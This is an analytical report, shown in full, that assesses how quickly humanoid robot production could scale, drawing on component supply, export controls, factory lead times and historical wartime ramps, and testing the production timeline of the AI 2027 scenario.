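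Robot makers may already use fewer strain wave reducers than Denain and Rivière assume. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Harmonic Reducers Market 2026* estimates that suppliers sold fewer than 100,000 a year for humanoids as of 2025, or about 6 per robot. New materials could also ease supply. Harmonic Drive Systems agreed in September 2026 to develop a resin version with another Japanese company, according to Daiwa Investor Relations.

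### How hands change the sum

The robot in Denain and Rivière's calculation has fairly simple hands. Harmonic Drive Systems counts about 15 reducers in a five-fingered hand, so two such hands would raise the company's total from about 20 reducers per robot to about 50.

Sources disagree about how many actuators Optimus has in its hands. Denain and Rivière say roughly 50 per hand, while McKinsey counts 50 across both hands, plus 28 in the body. McKinsey's figure is more plausible, since the five-fingered hand that Google DeepMind tested has only 22 joint movements. The table shows how the strain wave ceiling would change if every hand actuator needed a reducer from the same supply.

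| Hands | Strain wave reducers per robot | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hands, as in the original estimate | 12 | 1,000,000 |
| 15 more per hand | 42 | 286,000 |
| 25 more per hand | 62 | 194,000 |
| 50 more per hand | 112 | 107,000 |

Finger reducers are much smaller than those in other joints, so suppliers may have to build new production lines for them. Robots with simple grippers don't need finger reducers, and Denain and Rivière expect grippers to be good enough for much of the early demand, in warehouses and light manufacturing. If robots needed human-like hands from the start, the industry's maximum output would be much lower.

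### How fast suppliers are expanding

Based on suppliers' current plans, Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to assume that reducer output will at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They note that reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. McKinsey is more cautious about strain wave reducers, because each new production line needs special tools and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve the product.

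Laifual Drive made 256,900 strain wave reducers in the first half of 2026, 128% more than a year earlier, while running at 95% of capacity, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026*. By July it could make 64,800 a month, and it was aiming for 80,000 a month by the end of the year.

| Company or market | Measure | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
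| Laifual | Reducers made, first half of 2026 | 128% | 10 months |
| Leaderdrive (China) | Revenue, first half of 2026 | 39% | 25 months |
| Harmonic Drive Systems, Japan segment | Reducer orders, year to March 2026 | 27% | 35 months |
| All strain wave reducers in China | Forecast market value, 2026 | 26% | 36 months |

The Leaderdrive figure comes from Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*, the Japanese figure from Envalith, and the market forecast from Global Times. A quadrupling between 2025 and 2030 would mean doubling every 30 months, which is roughly the minimum rate that Denain and Rivière expect. Unit growth may be somewhat faster because prices are falling.

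If the whole industry matched Laifual's growth for three years, output would rise twelvefold, near the low end of the estimate for a demand shock. Laifual grew that fast under ordinary managers, which makes the estimate more credible. But it was also moving into a new plant and cutting prices to take customers from rivals, a source of growth that isn't available to the industry as a whole.

Money would probably not be the main obstacle. Laifual spent 77.8 million yuan (about $12 million) on equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026, and its capacity in July was about 20,000 reducers a month higher than its average for that half. At that rate, enough capacity for 10 million humanoids a year, with 12 reducers each, would cost about $6 billion. The true cost is higher, since Laifual had already paid for much of the building, but the kind of AI company in *AI 2027* could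 afford even several times as much.

#### Prices and delivery times

A shortage would normally raise prices, but so far they have fallen. Laifual's average reducer price dropped from about 795 yuan in 2023 to 571 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its revenue from reducers and related parts was less than 500 yuan per reducer sold. Part of the latest drop may reflect a shift towards smaller models, whose share of shipments doubled to 10.6%. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that high-precision parts have not had the steep price cuts seen in hands.

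Few suppliers publish delivery times, but dividing unfilled orders by monthly output gives a rough estimate of them. Laifual had more than 400,000 reducers on order at the end of July, about six months of work at full capacity. Harmonic Drive Systems' Japan segment had a backlog equal to less than three months of orders, although the backlog had grown 42% in a year. Both backlogs suggest that the factories are busy but that there is no severe shortage.

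Weak demand from humanoid makers is one reason for parts suppliers to be cautious about adding capacity. MarketPublishers estimates that a single automated line could make 100,000 to 200,000 strain wave reducers a year, more than all humanoid makers bought in 2025. Harmonic Drive Systems once aimed for 10 billion yen of humanoid sales in the year to March 2027, but in late 2025 it expected only 2.5 billion yen of orders in the year to March 2026, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). It thought orders might double or triple the following year, still short of the target. A supplier that had built factories for the full 10 billion yen would have had idle machines.

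If humanoid output kept doubling every eight months from about 55,000 in 2026, it would reach the present ceiling of 500,000 in a little over two years. By then suppliers should have at least doubled their output, so a general shortage of reducers before 2029 would be surprising unless demand suddenly jumped.

#### The next parts to run short

A demand shock would strain the supply of other parts as well as reducers. Making 15 million humanoids a year would require 12 times the present supply of torque sensors and encoders, and more than three times the supply of servo motors. McKinsey is especially concerned about the sensors that measure force and torque in all directions. Each one needs careful calibration, suppliers have automated little of the work, and carmakers do not buy enough of them to support large factories.

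Suppliers of complete joints also still have little capacity compared with what the fast view requires. The Chinese company EYOU has an automated line that can make 100,000 joints a year and plans to reach 300,000, according to hotel.report. At 28 joints per robot, its current capacity could supply about 3,600 robots a year, and its planned capacity about 10,700. The German car-parts maker Schaeffler plans to mass-produce humanoid gearboxes from 2027 but has not disclosed how many, according to Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*.

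### Magnets and export controls

A shortage of rare-earth magnets could stop robot production in one country while manufacturers in another still have plenty. A humanoid needs about 3.5 kilograms of them, according to IIoT World, so a million robots would need about 3,500 tonnes. China makes 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets, which are made by pressing and heating powder. If China stopped exporting them, robot makers, carmakers and arms companies in every other country would have to compete for the remaining 6%.

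China's main export controls, introduced in April 2025, require a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength in hot motors. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that these controls are still in force. China added much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them as part of a trade deal with the United States. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension covers controls on metals used in chips and other advanced products, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

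| Chinese export control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment and some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
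| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to US military users | In force |

If the October 2025 rules returned, foreign companies would need China's approval to export magnets containing even trace amounts of Chinese rare earths, according to CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*. The controls on processing equipment could also make it harder to build magnet factories elsewhere. In June 2026, China also announced that it would deny ten US companies export permits for dual-use goods, including rare earths and magnets (Sadden 2026).

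Getting a Chinese export licence for magnets matters more to robot makers than the price. After China introduced export controls in April 2025, magnets in Europe cost up to six times as much as in China. If the Chinese price were $60 a kilogram, the roughly 3.5 kg of magnets in one robot would cost about $1,260 at six times that price. A company could easily afford that, but it can't buy Chinese magnets at any price if China refuses to export them. McKinsey notes that Musk has said magnet shortages affected Optimus production.

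These controls are a stronger reason to doubt a rapid build-up in the United States than in China, where manufacturers already ship nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. Better AI might design motors that use fewer rare earths or speed up the building of magnet plants, but either would take time.

### How far Western makers depend on China

China dominates magnets far more than other parts. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* gives these shares of world capacity:

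| Part | China | Largest other producer listed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets in motors | 90% | Japan and the United States, 3% each |
| Precision bearings | 40% | Japan, 25% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | Japan, 30% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | Japan, 20% |

Western companies could therefore buy most parts elsewhere, but often at a higher price. The New York Times' *Why It's Nearly Impossible to Build a Robot Without China* (2026) argues that Chinese companies make robot parts at a scale and price that others can't match. Some US robot makers are trying to avoid Chinese suppliers. Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence* reports that 1X and Figure are making more of their own parts, including motors at 1X. Lin's *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (2026) reports that others are turning to Taiwan, where suppliers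 are moving from single parts to complete actuators.

A US company that makes its motors in California does not depend on Chinese motor makers, but it could still have to stop production if it lost its magnet supply. The best test of independence would be whether a Western maker can build thousands of robots a month with magnets from outside China.

### Which figures are public

| Series | How often it appears |
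|---|---|
| China's exports of rare-earth magnets, from its customs agency | Monthly |
| Harmonic Drive Systems' orders and backlog | Quarterly |
| Leaderdrive's revenue | Quarterly |
| Laifual's reducer output, capacity and unit cost | Every six months |
| Chinese export rules | Whenever the Ministry of Commerce changes them |
| Denain and Rivière's spreadsheet of world supply and parts per robot | Once, in April 2026 |

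Laifual's figures are especially useful because they count reducers instead of revenue, which can fall with prices even when output is rising. But no regular public series gives world output of planetary reducers, cycloidal reducers or roller screws, or how long buyers wait for them. An observer could therefore miss the start of a shortage in the parts that limit robot production the most, and might learn of it only when a robot maker blamed late deliveries for a missed target.

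## Building factories and raising output

A robot maker that can buy all the parts it needs still needs a factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 if cost is not a constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries. They think a company could convert an existing US car plant in 6 to 10 months, although Ford's latest conversion is taking longer.

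Construction time delays growth but does not determine its rate. A company that needs nine months to build one factory could start twenty on the same day and open them all nine months later. The growth rate depends on how many factories companies can start at once, which in turn depends on the supply of machinery, power equipment and construction workers.

### Six stages

A factory's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it reaches full output. Qualification is the testing that shows the production line can make good products, and the ramp is the increase in production from the first products to full output.

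| Stage | What better planning could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | Drawing up plans and applications | Official reviews and public consultation |
| Construction | Idle time between crews, work done twice | Moving heavy loads, waiting for concrete to harden |
| Equipment delivery | Late orders | The supplier's queue and production time |
| Installation | Clashes between pipes, cables and machines | Lifting and connecting each machine |
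| Qualification | The number of trial runs | Making and testing real products |
| Ramp | The search for the cause of each fault | Running the line until rare faults appear |

The stages overlap, so shortening one may not open the factory any sooner. If a building takes 12 months to construct and its transformer takes 29 months to arrive, halving the construction time won't move the opening date, because the factory will still lack power until the transformer is in place.

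Raising a new factory to full output can take longer than all the earlier steps, because one stopped station can stop the whole line. Small failure rates compound, as they do when a robot does a 100-step job. A line of 100 stations that each work 99% of the time would run only 37% of the time if the stoppages were independent and there was no stock of half-finished robots between stations. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 robots is hard to find before the line has made several thousand, though AI might then diagnose it in minutes.

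### Why Taiwan builds chip plants twice as fast

Chip plants offer the best evidence on separate stages. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives these figures from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 of them:

| Region | Permits and design | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 months | 24 months | 38 months |
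| Europe | 10–18 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| Taiwan | 6–13 months | 13 months | 19 months |

Permits and design explain less than half of the difference in how long the United States and Taiwan take to build a factory. Taiwanese builders start construction eight months earlier, and construction then takes them eleven months less. One reason is that US crews don't work around the clock. Another is that Taiwanese builders have more experience. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, told an industry meeting that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain because the builders "do it every day", according to Semiconductor Digest.

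A longer record also suggests that builders get faster with experience. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) analysed about 635 new chip plants from 1990 to 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the Americas. US builders became slower as they built fewer plants, going from an average of 665 days for 55 plants in the 1990s to 918 days for 22 plants in the 2010s. Chinese builders became faster as they built more, going from an average of 747 days for 75 plants in the 2000s to 675 days for 95 plants in the 2010s.

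VerWey mainly blames US regulation, but these figures count from the start of construction, so time spent getting permits beforehand cannot explain the slowdown. Lack of practice is a better explanation, although newer US plants may also have been more complicated.

This evidence partly supports the fast view. If Taiwanese crews can build a similar plant in half the time, much of the Western delay is not physically necessary, and AI with those crews' knowledge could coach others. Labour would still be a constraint. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large chip plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. At 35 million hours, the job would need about 8,800 full-time workers to finish in 24 months, or about 16,000 to finish in 13.

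Exyte also sells the kind of planning method that AI might greatly improve. In "virtual commissioning", engineers test the plant in a detailed computer model before construction starts, so they can find obstacles early. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* describes the method's use on a very large plant in Germany and lists energy and cost savings, but gives no figure for months saved.

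### Car plants, new and converted

Car plants are a closer comparison for robot factories, because both do mostly mechanical assembly.

| Plant | Start | First output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Shanghai, new | Broke ground January 2019 | Trial cars, October 2019 | About 10 months |
| Tesla Texas, new | Construction began July 2020 | First deliveries, April 2022 | 21 months |
| Ford Louisville, conversion | Last petrol cars December 2025 | Prototypes due early 2027 | 13 to 15 months |
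| Tesla Fremont, conversion | Last Model S and X May 2026 | Several hundred robots a week, August 2026 | About 3 months |

Denain and Rivière give eight months for Tesla's Shanghai factory, but Tesla counted ten, according to Ding's *Tesla’s Shanghai Factory Edges Closer to Full Operation With Successful Pre-Production* (2019). By then the plant had built four cars. Tesla had signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and received approval to use the land that October, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). It expected to reach 1,000 cars a week by the end of 2019 (Fortune, 2019), about a fifth of the plant's initial capacity of 250,000 a year. Getting from the agreement to a fifth of initial capacity therefore took at least seventeen months, including those ten, for a car that Tesla already knew how to make.

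Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant to make electric trucks is the clearest evidence that reusing an old factory can be slow. Denain and Rivière cite it as taking 8 to 10 months. InsideEVs reported the end of petrol-car production there in December 2025. According to Newcomb's *Ford Fathom on Track* (2026), crews had emptied the building by February 2026, but Ford does not expect prototypes until the first quarter of 2027 and customer trucks until later that year. In August, Ford said it had finished the conversion in under a year, then issued a correction saying work was still under way (Kothari, *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*).

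Part of the delay comes from how much Ford is changing. Crews removed 25,000 tons of old equipment and poured 230,000 square feet of concrete because Ford is replacing the single moving line with three that join near the end. A company that kept more of the old layout could go faster. But a robot maker would have little use for a car plant's paint shop or body presses, so it might have to gut the building too.

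Tesla's conversion at Fremont went much faster at first. Tesla was already making a few dozen Optimus robots a week in small test batches when it stopped making the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026 and moved their workers to Optimus. By August it was making several hundred robots a week, about ten times as many as in the second quarter, and managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, according to Lambert.

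Most of Fremont's lead time goes to raising output after the line is installed. Tesla installed most of the line in about five months, but Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach full speed, about 17 months after the last car. Going from 400 robots a week in August 2026 to 20,000 a week in October 2027 would mean doubling output every two and a half months.

These cases make the car-plant conversions in *AI 2027* look very fast. In its slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts buying plants in February 2028, and output is heading for a million robots a month by the middle of the year. On Ford's timetable, a plant that closed that February would make its first prototypes in spring 2029. On Tesla's, it would make hundreds of robots a week by May 2028 and reach full speed in July 2029 at the earliest. Superintelligent managers would have to cut Tesla's 17 months to full speed to four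 or five.

### Waiting for power equipment

New factories, data centres and power plants need transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again for use. US buyers waited about six months for a transformer in 2022 and now wait more than two years, according to a Johns Hopkins University study reported in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). The underlying paper (Dvorkin, 2026) notes that plans for expanding power systems often assume such equipment is readily available.

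| Equipment | Wait in the United States |
|---|---|
| Largest transformers, which connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks on average |
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average |
| Bushings, which carry current through a transformer's casing | About two years |
| Switchgear, which controls and cuts off current | 44 weeks on average in mid-2025 |

The transformer figures come from Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), which cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The bushing figure comes from Patel's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026), and the switchgear figure comes from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Some orders take much longer, up to four years according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

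Most of the two-year wait for a transformer is probably time in a queue, since transformers have not become four times harder to make since 2022. A very rich AI company could pay to move to the front. Data-centre developers already pay extra for speed, and utilities have to bid against them. But moving one buyer up the queue delays others, so money can speed up a single project far more than it can speed up all of them together. For the same reason, Musk's quickly built data centre is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could build.

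Buyers can also keep the delay from holding up a project by ordering early. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. This works for growth that companies expect, but it would not help much in a sudden industrial explosion unless AI companies had ordered years in advance.

Siemens Energy and Eaton plan to open US transformer plants in 2027, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. The Johns Hopkins researchers still expect a shortfall of nearly 15% by 2030 if electricity demand is high, and new plants will not help if they can't get bushings. Imports supply about 80% of large US transformers, and new US restrictions on foreign equipment could disrupt those imports, according to Kizhakedath (2026) in *US Ban on Chinese Power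 Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*.

A converted car plant avoids much of this delay because it already has a grid connection. The shortage therefore gives little reason to doubt that output could reach a million robots a year, but more reason to doubt later doublings, which would need new power stations, data centres and chip plants. An advanced chip plant can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, according to VerWey. Utilities are also the slowest part of the economy to double in Binder's model.

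### Floor space and workers

Denain and Rivière estimate the necessary factory space from Agility's 70,000-square-foot RoboFab. If it can really make 6,000 humanoids a year, that is about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, so the estimate is reasonable. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 37 plants the size of Ford's in Louisville. Tesla's Texas plant has about 10 million square feet of floor space, so 11 plants of that size would be enough, not the roughly 20 that Denain and Rivière give.

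They allow 2,000 construction workers for each of their 20 plants, or 40,000 in all, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. The estimate for running the plants looks low.

| Basis for the estimate | Staff needed to make 10 million humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière's range | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Tesla Shanghai's ratio of staff to cars in 2023 | About 270,000 |
| Agility's planned staff per square foot at RoboFab | About 790,000 |

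Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot than RoboFab, and they are probably right. Even finding 790,000 workers would not be a major obstacle in *AI 2027*, where AI has put millions of people out of work. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and companies could train people while builders finished the factories.

Skilled building workers are harder to find. Exyte expects US chip plants alone to need about 60,000 more through the end of the decade, and Blaschitz thinks automation and robotic equipment will help fill the gap. Better evidence than these expectations would come from comparing two similar sites, one with robots and one without, on hours of human labour per square metre and the date each stage ended. If robots saved labour but the building opened no sooner, they would make factories cheaper without speeding up growth much.

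### Growth under urgent demand

*AI 2027* compares its robot build-up to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Denain and Rivière measured how much production accelerated in that war and in more recent demand shocks. The last two columns below are calculated from their annual multipliers.

| Case | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
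|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Camera-guided (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

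Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, a demand shock makes the annual growth factor of output 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Doubling that factor adds one doubling of output a year, so a shock adds between half a doubling and slightly more than one.

Their range excludes the highest case, synthetic rubber, and the lowest, drones. Excluding rubber is easy to justify because production started from almost nothing, so any new factory made the growth rate enormous. Building the industry still took four years, despite huge government spending. Excluding drones is harder to justify. Drone makers didn't need conventional factories, since production started in small workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. The measured acceleration was modest, but this may be because the figure is a world total, which could hide much faster growth in Ukraine.

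Car plants can switch to making other complicated machines, so they should be able to switch to robots. Robot output should also be able to keep growing quickly for years while demand lasts, as output did in these cases. Wartime production fell sharply as soon as governments stopped buying, so a robot boom that depended on state orders could end just as suddenly.

Other features of the historical cases may not apply to robots. Wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, while a robot company has to outbid other buyers. Armies also knew that tanks and shells worked, whereas Tesla is still redesigning its robot. And the cases are mostly ramps that succeeded, so they overstate how well ramps usually go. However, robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in the table, giving companies a stronger incentive to remove each bottleneck.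 Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Projecting humanoid output to 2030

Denain and Rivière apply the historical range to a shock at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid makers will then be producing 200,000 robots a year, with output doubling every nine months, which is slower than the current pace. The counts for 2026 fit this starting point well. A total of about 55,000 humanoids in 2026 implies roughly that annual rate at mid-year, and two doublings over the next eighteen months would raise it to 220,000.

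A nine-month doubling time gives an annual multiplier of 2^(12/9), or 2.52. If the shock multiplies this by *a*, the annual rate three years later is

200,000 × (2.52 × *a*)³

| Acceleration *a* | Annual multiplier | Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shock) | 2.5 | 3.2 million |
| 1.2 (drones) | 3.0 | 5.4 million |
| 1.4 (low end of the range) | 3.5 | 8.8 million |
| 1.7 (US tanks) | 4.4 | 17 million |
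| 2.2 (high end of the range) | 5.5 | 34 million |
| 4.65 (synthetic rubber) | 11.7 | 322 million |

Denain and Rivière round the range to 10 to 30 million. Small differences in acceleration compound over three years, so an acceleration of 2.2 gives almost four times as many robots as 1.4. US tanks are probably the best single guide, because tank production was already growing about 2.5-fold a year before it accelerated, as humanoid production would be.

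Their estimate from physical constraints is lower, with 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands. The estimate is lower mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. If output stayed on trend in 2028 and accelerated only in 2029 and 2030, the same formula would give 6.3 to 15.5 million, much closer to the physical estimate.

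The "clearly achievable" figure is conservative. Output would reach 3.2 million even without a demand shock if it kept doubling every nine months, although nobody knows whether it would keep growing that fast without one.

| Kind of robot | Projection from demand shocks | Clearly achievable | Plausible with faster expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
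| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The two methods give much closer results for drones than for legged robots. Drone makers can expand without waiting for a large factory to be built, and they don't need precision reducers, so physical constraints slow their growth less, relative to the historical rate.

### The remaining gap to *AI 2027*

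Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoid production at the end of 2030 is about 420,000 to 830,000 a month. *AI 2027* has a million robots a month two years earlier. Going from 200,000 humanoids a year to 12 million a year within one year would be a sixtyfold increase, with output doubling every two months.

Counting only humanoids overstates the growth the scenario requires, because the scenario also includes other machines. On current trends, the world would make about 500,000 quadrupeds and 680,000 robotic arms a year by the end of 2027. Adding these to the starting point cuts the required growth to about ninefold in a year, which is still nearly twice the growth in the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table.

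Including robots that build robots would probably make little difference to Denain and Rivière's figures for 2030. Human workers could staff the early factories, so robots would mainly help by speeding up construction and parts production, and only after companies had made many robots.

Superhuman management, which they also leave out, matters more because it could shorten every stage from the start. A commenter under *How quickly could robots scale up* suggests adjusting wartime growth upwards, perhaps fivefold, to allow for superintelligence. Kokotajlo made a similar argument to Rodriguez, pointing out that AI companies have roughly tripled the computing power they use for training each year, in peacetime and with ordinary managers. But part of that growth comes from better chips and longer training runs, so it overstates how fast anyone can build.

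The table shows how such a speed-up would raise humanoid production, starting from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. It uses the doubling times that the historical range implies and leaves out the initial delay for building factories.

| Speed-up from better management | Doubling time | When output reaches 12 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 to 6.6 months | Mid-2030 to early 2031 |
| Twofold | 2.4 to 3.3 months | Spring to summer 2029 |
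| Fivefold | 1.0 to 1.3 months | Summer 2028 |

A fivefold speed-up would more than meet the scenario's date, but it is only a guess. The best measured example of what better builders can achieve is the gap between Taiwanese and US chip plants, which is about twofold. Chinese robot makers would have less to gain because they already build quickly. Even a twofold speed-up would require suppliers of reducers, sensors and machine tools to double their output about every three months once robot makers had used up the existing supply.

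## Trend lines through 2028 and what each would show

Robot statistics from the next two years can't settle the dispute directly, because the fast view predicts explosive physical growth only after AI can do nearly all the thinking that people now do at work. Until then, both views predict fairly ordinary growth, so a low number of robots in 2028 would refute neither. Rapid growth wouldn't confirm the fast view if most of the new robots were used for entertainment, because that wouldn't show that robots can staff a factory.

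The required kind of AI may well not exist by 2028. Cotra wrote in the Planned Obsolescence post that if AI agents replaced everyone in AI research today, progress would probably "grind to a halt within weeks". Cotra expects it to take about four years for AI to contribute more to that research than people do, and expects automated mines and chip plants to come later.

Uncertainty about whether capable AI will arrive in time makes robot production weaker evidence about how fast AI could expand physical capacity. Suppose an observer thinks capable AI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it does, the observer gives the world a 50% chance of making a million humanoids in 2028 on the fast view and a 5% chance on the slow view. If it doesn't, the chance is 5% on both. The overall chance on the fast view is then 14% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%). If the observer started with 25% confidence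 in the fast view and the world missed the million, that confidence would fall only to 23%. If the observer knew the AI had arrived in time, the same miss would lower it to 15%.

### What early evidence can test

Observers can now check the fast view's assumptions about physical processes, but fast results would support the view more strongly than slow results would count against it. If ordinary managers bring a robot factory to full output in six months, that pace is possible. If they take two years, superintelligent managers might still be faster. Similarly, a supplier that triples its output of reducers in two years would show that reducers need not limit robot production for long, while a supplier that grows slowly may just lack orders.

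Observers can also check assumptions about learning curves. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate because the cost of robots will halve after every one to five doublings of cumulative production. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that implies a much shallower curve. The bank expects the cost of a humanoid's parts to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030, and annual shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grew at a constant rate, the total ever made would rise from about 19,000 at the end of 2025 to about 2.4 million at the end of 2030, so cost would halve only once in seven doublings. If parts instead reached $17,000 by the end of 2028, cost would have halved in about five doublings, at the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

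Robot prices are a poor measure of production costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Unitree cut its price from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months, and estimates that about two-thirds of the lower price is still gross margin on its G1 model. On that estimate, the robot would cost about $9,000 to make, so Unitree could halve the price again without improving its manufacturing.

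The strong AI of 2026 has clearly improved robot control, since agents built on language models now lead a simulated test of 120 robot tasks. There is no comparable result showing that it has shortened factory building. Exyte doesn't report how much time its computer models of chip plants save, and Ford's conversion in Louisville is taking longer than older estimates for such work. This is mild evidence against the view that AI could expand physical capacity quickly. The evidence would be stronger if a company built two similar plants, planned only one of them with AI, and found that both took equally long.

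### Eight signposts

The 2028 thresholds below are illustrative and original to this report. Results between the two thresholds would not strongly favour either view.

| Signpost | Late 2026 | 2028 value favouring the fast view | 2028 value favouring the slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped in a year | 50,000 to 60,000 | over 960,000 | under 240,000 |
| Share of new humanoids doing unaided paid work | unknown, but 18% went to factories and warehouses | over 50% | under 20% |
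| Success at new jobs in unseen workplaces | 60% to 80% on new tasks in company tests | over 99% | under 90% |
| Share of humanoids still working after 5,000 hours | no reliable fleet figure | over 80% | under 50% |
| Industrial robots installed in a year | 655,000 (forecast) | over 1 million | under 750,000 |
| World output of planetary and cycloidal reducers | about 5 million a year | over 15 million | under 7.5 million |
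| Time from starting a robot factory to full output | at least 17 months at Tesla's converted plant | under 9 months | over 18 months |
| Hours of factory labour per humanoid | about 170 at Agility's planned staffing | under 25 | over 50 |

#### Humanoid output

If the world ships 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and shipments double every *d* months, it will ship 60,000 × 2^(24/*d*) in 2028.

| Doubling time | Humanoids shipped in 2028 |
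|---|---|
| 6 months | 960,000 |
| 9 months | about 380,000 |
| 12 months | 240,000 |
| 16 months | about 170,000 |

The fast threshold therefore requires the six-month doubling of recent years to continue. Most analysts expect shipments to grow more slowly.

| Forecaster | Starting figure | Forecast for 2030 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 in 2026 | 500,000 | 16 months |
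| Bank of America | 90,000 in 2026 | 1.2 million | 13 months |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 28,000 in 2026 | 446,000 | 12 months |
| IDC, April 2026 | 18,000 in 2025 | over 510,000 | 12 months |

The first forecast comes from GDN Online, Morgan Stanley's from the Shanghai Stock Exchange and the last from IDC. By October, IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000, which shortens the implied doubling time to 11 months. Falling short of 960,000 is likely but far from certain, because analysts have underestimated this market before.

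Even the fast threshold would be only a twelfth of the rate in *AI 2027*. But if output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the scenario's figure of a million robots a month in spring 2030, a little over a year late. This could happen without superintelligent managers or robots that build robots.

#### Useful work, skill and durability

The two views differ tenfold in the number of robots doing useful work, compared with fourfold in output alone. Half of 960,000 humanoids is 480,000 working robots, while a fifth of 240,000 is 48,000. Observers can also check a forecast from early 2026, in which Counterpoint Research expected logistics, manufacturing and car-making to take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027, four times the share that factories and warehouses took in the first half of 2026.

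The success-rate thresholds depend on how many robots one person can look after. Suppose each job takes five minutes and a person needs another five to fix each failure. At a 70% success rate, a robot fails 3.6 times an hour and takes up 18 minutes of someone's time, so one person can look after about three robots. At 90% the number is ten, and at 99% it is 100.

An overall success rate would hide which jobs robots had learned. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rates each task on a five-step scale from early research to production deployment. In February 2026, robots were already picking varied goods in warehouses with over 99% reliability. In the laboratory, they could connect the cables inside a PC case only with significant limitations, although the battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability for humanoids that plugged flexible cables into battery packs. Assembling an unfamiliar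 piece of IKEA furniture was at the early research stage. In the closest demonstration, a robot positioned the planks and a person did all the screwing. Factory building needs a lot of cabling and assembly, so pilot deployments of those two jobs by 2028 would support the fast view more than better warehouse picking would.

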